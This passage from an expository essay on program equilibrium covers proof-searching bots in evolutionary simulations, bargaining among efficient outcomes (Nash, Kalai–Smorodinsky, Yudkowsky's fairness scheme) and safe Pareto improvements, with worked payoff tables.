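One of the trolls, DupocTrollBot, cooperates with every program except DupocBot. DefectBot therefore gets 3 against it, while DupocBot gets 0. In 23 of the runs with ten programs, this difference left the population at mutual defection when the simulation ended. Full cooperation returned in the runs with twelve programs because CIMCIC behaves much like DupocBot, but the troll cooperates with it.

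The results above also depend on an unsettled question about proof length in DupocBot's matches against DBot and EBot. Both programs simulate DupocBot against DefectBot, so to predict that they will cooperate, DupocBot needs a short proof that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. The results assume that no such short proof exists. If one does, about 96 per cent of populations reach full cooperation with the eight programs, and the other 41 are still defecting at the end.

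The choice of starting populations also favours cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues drew them at random, with every mixture of the eight programs equally likely, so DefectBots make up an eighth of the population on average. The probability that they make up more than half is (1/2)⁷, or less than 1 per cent, and for more than nine-tenths it is one in ten million. The simulations therefore show what happens to a varied population, but are a weak test of whether cooperation can emerge where nearly all agents defect.

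DupocBots can spread among DefectBots, but very slowly. If DupocBots are a share x of the population, each averages a payoff of 2x, because it gains only when it meets another DupocBot, while a DefectBot gets 0. Starting from one in a million, DupocBots take about half a million units of time to become common, compared with about seven for a program with a constant advantage of 2. In a finite population, a single DupocBot has no copy to meet, so it scores the same as the DefectBots around it.

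## Choosing among several efficient outcomes

The fifth premise of the efficiency argument is that players who leave an inefficient outcome can settle on one of the better ones. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they have many to choose from. Suppose Row alone defects in a share s of the rounds and both players cooperate in the rest. Row then averages 3 + 2s per round, and Column averages 3 − 3s.

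| Share of rounds in which only Row defects | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 4.33 | 1 |

All the outcomes in the table are efficient, as are those for every share in between. Reversing the roles gives an equal number of efficient outcomes that favour Column. Programs that compare source code can sustain any of these outcomes in equilibrium. Row prefers the bottom of the table and Column the top, and efficiency is not a reason to choose one over the other.

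### Clashing demands

Suppose Row submits a program that follows the cycle for (4, 1.5) if the opponent's text matches its own, and otherwise defects in every round. Column submits a similar program for (1.5, 4). The texts differ, so both programs defect throughout and each player averages 1. That is 3 less than each demanded, 2 less than mutual cooperation would have given them, and 0.5 less than each would have got by accepting the other's demand.

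Giving in is not clearly better, though. Suppose a flexible program accepts whatever its opponent demands, and cooperates in every round with another flexible program. The choice between insisting and being flexible is then itself a game.

| | Column insists | Column is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists** | 1, 1 | 4, 1.5 |
| **Row is flexible** | 1.5, 4 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call a game like this Chicken, after two drivers heading towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If Column insists with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 4 − 3q from insisting and 3 − 1.5q from being flexible, so insisting is better whenever q is below 2/3. The game has three equilibria. In the first, Row insists and Column is flexible, and in the second the roles are reversed. In the third, each player insists with probability 2/3, so their demands clash with probability 4/9 and each has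 an expected payoff of 2.

Reading the opponent's code doesn't remove the danger, as DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) show in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their example, two people delegate the choice of a meeting time to software assistants. Each person gets 3 from meeting at their own favourite time, 1 from meeting at the other's favourite time or at a third time, and 0 if the assistants choose different times. Each expects the other's program to demand its owner's favourite time but give in to any program that always demands the other person's favourite. The best reply is therefore a program that always demands one's own favourite time. If both people reason this way, neither program gives in and they don't meet.

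### Programs that search for proofs in other games

FairBot's method extends to any outcome X of any game. The extended program plays its part in X if PA proves that the opponent will play its part in X, and otherwise makes a fallback move. By Löb's theorem, two such programs with the same target reach it, whether the target is fair or lopsided. If their targets require different moves, neither finds the proof it needs and both fall back. Players choosing among these programs therefore still have to coordinate on a target.

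Barasz and colleagues list the choice among efficient outcomes as an open problem. They write that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but that these counterparts give no insight into how to resolve that game. They expect further trouble when three players must divide a prize by majority vote.

The forum post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives an example of this problem. Three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if at least two of them propose it. Whatever the pirates plan to do, some pair could gain by agreeing to split the third pirate's share. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium, and replacing the pirates with modal agents doesn't create one.

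Restricting players to modal agents can also remove an equilibrium that the original game had. In the game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. But modal agents don't randomise, and the post proves that for any finite set of them, some modal agent beats them all. The proof works because a modal agent's move eventually stops changing along the chain of worlds. From then on, an agent wins if it always makes the move that would have won at the world below. A modal agent can imitate this behaviour against any finite set of opponents.

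A player who chooses among modal agents at random puts nearly all the probability on some finite set. The opponent can choose an agent that beats every agent in that set, and so win almost every time. Each player could do this to the other, so no pair of strategies is stable. Letting the agents themselves randomise restores the equilibrium.

The post proves a more encouraging result for randomising agents. If the players are in an equilibrium where each submits one particular agent, and some other choice of one agent each would be better for everyone, they can target an efficient improvement of this kind. Each player then submits a new agent that plays its part in the target if it can prove that the others will, and otherwise reverts to the old equilibrium. These new agents form an equilibrium that the players cannot all improve on without randomising over which agent to submit. But the construction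 works for every suitable target, so it doesn't help the players choose one.

That last qualification matters when the players would do best by taking turns exploiting each other, as they would if T were 7 instead of 5. They can then reach the frontier only if one player always exploits the other, with chance deciding who. Modal agents can carry out this lottery even when the players randomise separately, because one agent's move can depend on which agent it meets. But the post shows that no equilibrium reaches the frontier if the agents' ranks have an upper limit. One of the exploiting agents would then have the highest rank, and the victim could submit a new agent that detects it and defects against it. Whether every game has an efficient equilibrium when ranks are unlimited is an open question.

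### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

Bargaining theory tries to single out one point on the frontier. It describes a bargaining problem by the feasible set and a disagreement point, which is what the players get if they fail to agree. Here that is mutual defection, with payoffs of (1, 1). In 1950, John Nash listed four conditions that a reasonable rule for choosing an outcome should meet:

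- **Efficiency.** The chosen outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- **Symmetry.** If the players' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- **Independence of scale.** Measuring one player's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the outcome.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some outcomes that the rule did not choose become unavailable, and the disagreement point stays the same, the choice stays the same.

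Nash proved that exactly one rule meets all four conditions. It chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over disagreement, which in the running example is (x − 1)(y − 1), where x is Row's payoff and y is Column's. At (3, 3) the product is 2 × 2 = 4, while at (4, 1.5) it is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. On the edge that favours Row, y = (15 − 3x)/2, so the product is (x − 1)(13 − 3x)/2, which falls as x rises above 3. By symmetry, the product also falls on the other edge as y rises above 3, so the Nash solution is mutual cooperation.

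Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the fourth condition in 1975 and replaced it with monotonicity. This condition says that if new outcomes raise the most Column could get at each level of Row's payoff, while the most Row could get stays the same, Column should not end up with less. The only rule that meets this condition and Nash's first three gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the running example, each could gain at most 13/3 − 1 = 10/3. At (3, 3) each gains 2, or 60 per cent of that maximum, so the solution is again mutual cooperation.

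Both solutions select (3, 3) because both require efficiency and symmetry, and (3, 3) is the only efficient outcome of this symmetric game with equal payoffs. The conditions on which the solutions differ are not needed for this result.

The solutions diverge once the players' positions differ. Suppose the players cannot agree to any arrangement in which Column defects while Row cooperates. The individually rational outcomes then form a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (13/3, 1) and (3, 3). The Nash solution is still (3, 3), because that outcome remains available. But Column can now gain at most 2, while Row can still gain up to 10/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution keeps Row's and Column's gains in the same ratio as these maximums, 5 to 3, and so moves to about (3.38, 2.43). The two conditions differ on whether Column should lose by giving up options that neither player was going to use.

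Both theories assume in their first condition that the outcome is efficient, so neither shows that rational players will reach an efficient outcome. A rule that always left the players at the disagreement point would meet every other condition on both lists. Using these solutions to defend the efficiency argument would therefore be circular. They are better understood as proposals for how to choose among efficient outcomes once the players have decided to choose one.

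Players who accept different proposals can still clash. In the asymmetric example, if Row insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Column on Nash's, both get 1, although they disagree only about whether Row should get 3 or 3.38.

### Dealing with a different idea of fairness

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes a way to limit this loss. Its example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0 between programs that can read each other's code. Steady cooperation gives each player 12 and steady defection gives each 8. Suppose the opponent will agree only to an arrangement that gives you 9 and the opponent 14. You would gain 1 over steady defection by accepting, but if you were known to accept any efficient bargain, opponents would offer you only bargains like this one. Yudkowsky therefore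 considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse.

Refusing outright hurts both players when the opponent is sincere. If the opponent believes that (11, 13) is fair and you believe that (12, 12) is, mutual refusal leaves both of you with 8. Yudkowsky suggests accepting an outcome like (10, 11) instead. You get less than you think is fair, but the opponent also gets less than the 12 they would have got by agreeing to your terms, so they have no reason to exaggerate what they think is fair. More generally, each player prepares a list that starts with the outcome they consider fair and continues with outcomes that are worse for both players and less fair to themselves. The players settle on the outcome where their lists meet.

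A comment on *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes a randomized version, in which a player is more likely to reject an offer the more unfair it is, so that the other side's expected payoff falls as it demands more. Suppose Column considers (3, 3) fair and Row demands (4, 1.5). If Column accepts with probability p and both defect otherwise, Row's expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Row could have had 3 by asking for (3, 3), so it gains nothing from the larger demand as long as p is at most 2/3. The table gives this maximum acceptance probability for each demand.

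| Row's demand | Highest acceptance probability | Row's expected payoff | Column's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 2.7 | 0.91 | 3 | 2.55 |
| 3.5, 2.25 | 0.80 | 3 | 2 |
| 4, 1.5 | 0.67 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 4.33, 1 | 0.60 | 3 | 1 |

If Column accepts slightly less often than this, Row does worse by demanding more than 3 than by asking for (3, 3). Neither agent loses anything from this policy if Row asks for (3, 3). If Row still demands (4, 1.5), negotiations break down at least one time in three, and the expected payoffs are at most 3 for Row and 1.33 for Column. Compared with always accepting, Row loses at least 1 and Column at least 0.17 or so. Always refusing would also deter Row, but both would get only 1 if Row made the demand anyway.

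Once Row's demand is final, Column would do better to accept it. Column's policy therefore deters Row only if Column cannot abandon it, as when Column has already submitted a program that follows the policy.

The losses are larger when both players claim more than an equal share. *Cooperative Oracles*, a post that formalises Yudkowsky's proposal, considers a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives 0, and one-sided defection gives 2 to the defector and −1 to the cooperator. Each player thinks it fair to get 1.1 while the other gets 0.8. For every unit by which their own payoff falls short of 1.1, they require the other's to fall 0.1 below 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each a payoff u that satisfies

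u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u),

so u is about 0.77. Each player claimed 0.1 more than mutual cooperation would have given them, and each ends up with 0.23 less.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each player what the other considers fair, which would be 0.8 each in this example. Both players do better this way, and a player still gains nothing by exaggerating their own claim. But a player's idea of fairness then affects only the opponent's payoff. Another commenter objected that a player would lose nothing by naming a stingy share for the opponent, out of spite or as a threat. Yudkowsky's extra penalty gives players a reason to avoid this. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, his outcome approaches Armstrong's.

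Yudkowsky assumes that each player already has a definition of fairness, and he doesn't derive one. He also warns that the penalty must take account of the opponent's alternatives. A seller who offers only half the usual quantity at a less fair price doesn't deter a customer from haggling if the shop next door will sell the other half on the same terms.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who can't agree on what is fair may still agree on a change that helps both, no matter what would have happened without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called such changes safe Pareto improvements in 2022. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as a war would. They don't have to agree on what those chances are or who deserves the territory.

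To judge an ordinary agreement, players must predict how they would play without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of two people deciding whether to play Chicken or each receive $5. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that each player may expect to dare while the other swerves, in which case no compromise looks good to both. Even a player who expects to swerve has a reason to pretend otherwise.

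Their solution is to replace the game with one that has the same structure and better payoffs. In their version of Chicken, Column has a third move, conceding, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column never concedes, because swerving is always better, but the players can use that move in an agreement. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit to moves and payments that depend on what they wrote.

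| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Row dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Column dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only Row writes "dare", for instance, Row dares, Column concedes, and Row gives Column 3 of the 8. Each payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which of two gambles a player prefers, so the players have the same reasons for daring or swerving as before. If they make the same choices in both games, neither player can lose by switching to the new one, and at least one gains.

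The guarantee depends on players acting in corresponding ways in games with the same structure, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explicitly assumes. This is plausible for players who care only about expected payoffs. But Chicken has several equilibria, and players who choose among them by habit or by what stands out might treat a loss of 2 from a crash differently from a loss of 9.

Many games have no such improvement, including the contest between insisting and flexible programs. Three of its four outcomes are already efficient, so raising one player's payoff in them would lower the other's. An improvement must therefore leave Row's payoffs of 4, 3 and 1.5 unchanged. A rule that multiplies every payoff by one number and adds another can do this only by leaving all payoffs unchanged, including the 1 from a clash. Payments between the players don't help either, because mutual cooperation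 already gives the highest total, and its payoff of 3 lies between each player's best and worst.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by adding an outsider. The players commit to cooperating in every round, which produces a total of 6, and then divide the money as if they had played the original contest. If both insist, each keeps 1 and the outsider gets the remaining 4. If only one insists, the outsider gets 0.5. The outsider buys the right to these sums in advance. If the outsider expects each player to insist with probability 2/3, the right is worth 4 × 4/9 + 0.5 × 4/9 = 2. The players split that price, which raises each one's expected payoff from 2 to 3.

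The players benefit from any positive price, even if they disagree about how likely a clash is, while the outsider takes an ordinary bet and can lose. But payoffs must be transferable, like money. The players also must not commit to a way of playing before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. Finally, they must not learn anything about each other from the price.

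To see how often the other methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Committing to a single outcome that was at least as good as every plausible result worked in 7.5 per cent of the games. Replacing the game worked in 9 per cent without payments and in 46 per cent with them. In about 70 per cent of the games where replacement with payments worked, only one player could gain. In others, the players would have preferred different improvements, so they would have had to bargain over which to adopt.

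DiGiovanni and colleagues address this remaining problem with programs that renegotiate. Each program contains a default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. When two such programs meet, they work out what their defaults would do. If both rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, they play it. Otherwise, they play their defaults. Two insisting programs that both replaced a clash with mutual cooperation would get 3 each instead of 1.

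DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that, unless the two programs reach an agreement, the opponent treats a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default. Given this assumption, a player never expects to lose by renegotiating. Without it, a player might worry that a willingness to renegotiate would invite tougher demands, because a clash would then do the opponent less harm.

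The players may still disagree about the replacement, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a set of outcomes. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each player can safely accept any improvement that gives the opponent no more than the opponent's worst efficient payoff. Being more stubborn to get such an offer doesn't benefit the opponent, because every efficient agreement would give them at least as much. The set also has to depend on the opponent's program. Otherwise, an outcome added to reach agreement with a stubborn opponent might replace a better one against a flexible opponent.

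If both players do this, each gets at least their own worst efficient payoff. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1, so two assistants that would have chosen different times meet at the third time instead. The result assumes that players don't expect to be punished for these additions, and that they include them whenever doing so wouldn't lower their own payoff.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher payoff can be guaranteed in this way, even over many rounds of renegotiation. Each player may offer only a tiny improvement in each round because it expects the other to concede almost everything in the last one. If both do this, they finish barely above the guaranteed level.

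In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the guarantee gives the players nothing extra. The efficient frontier includes outcomes where one player defects and the other cooperates, so a player's worst efficient payoff is 0. If the players consider only individually rational outcomes, the worst efficient payoff rises to 1, but they already get 1 when their demands are incompatible.
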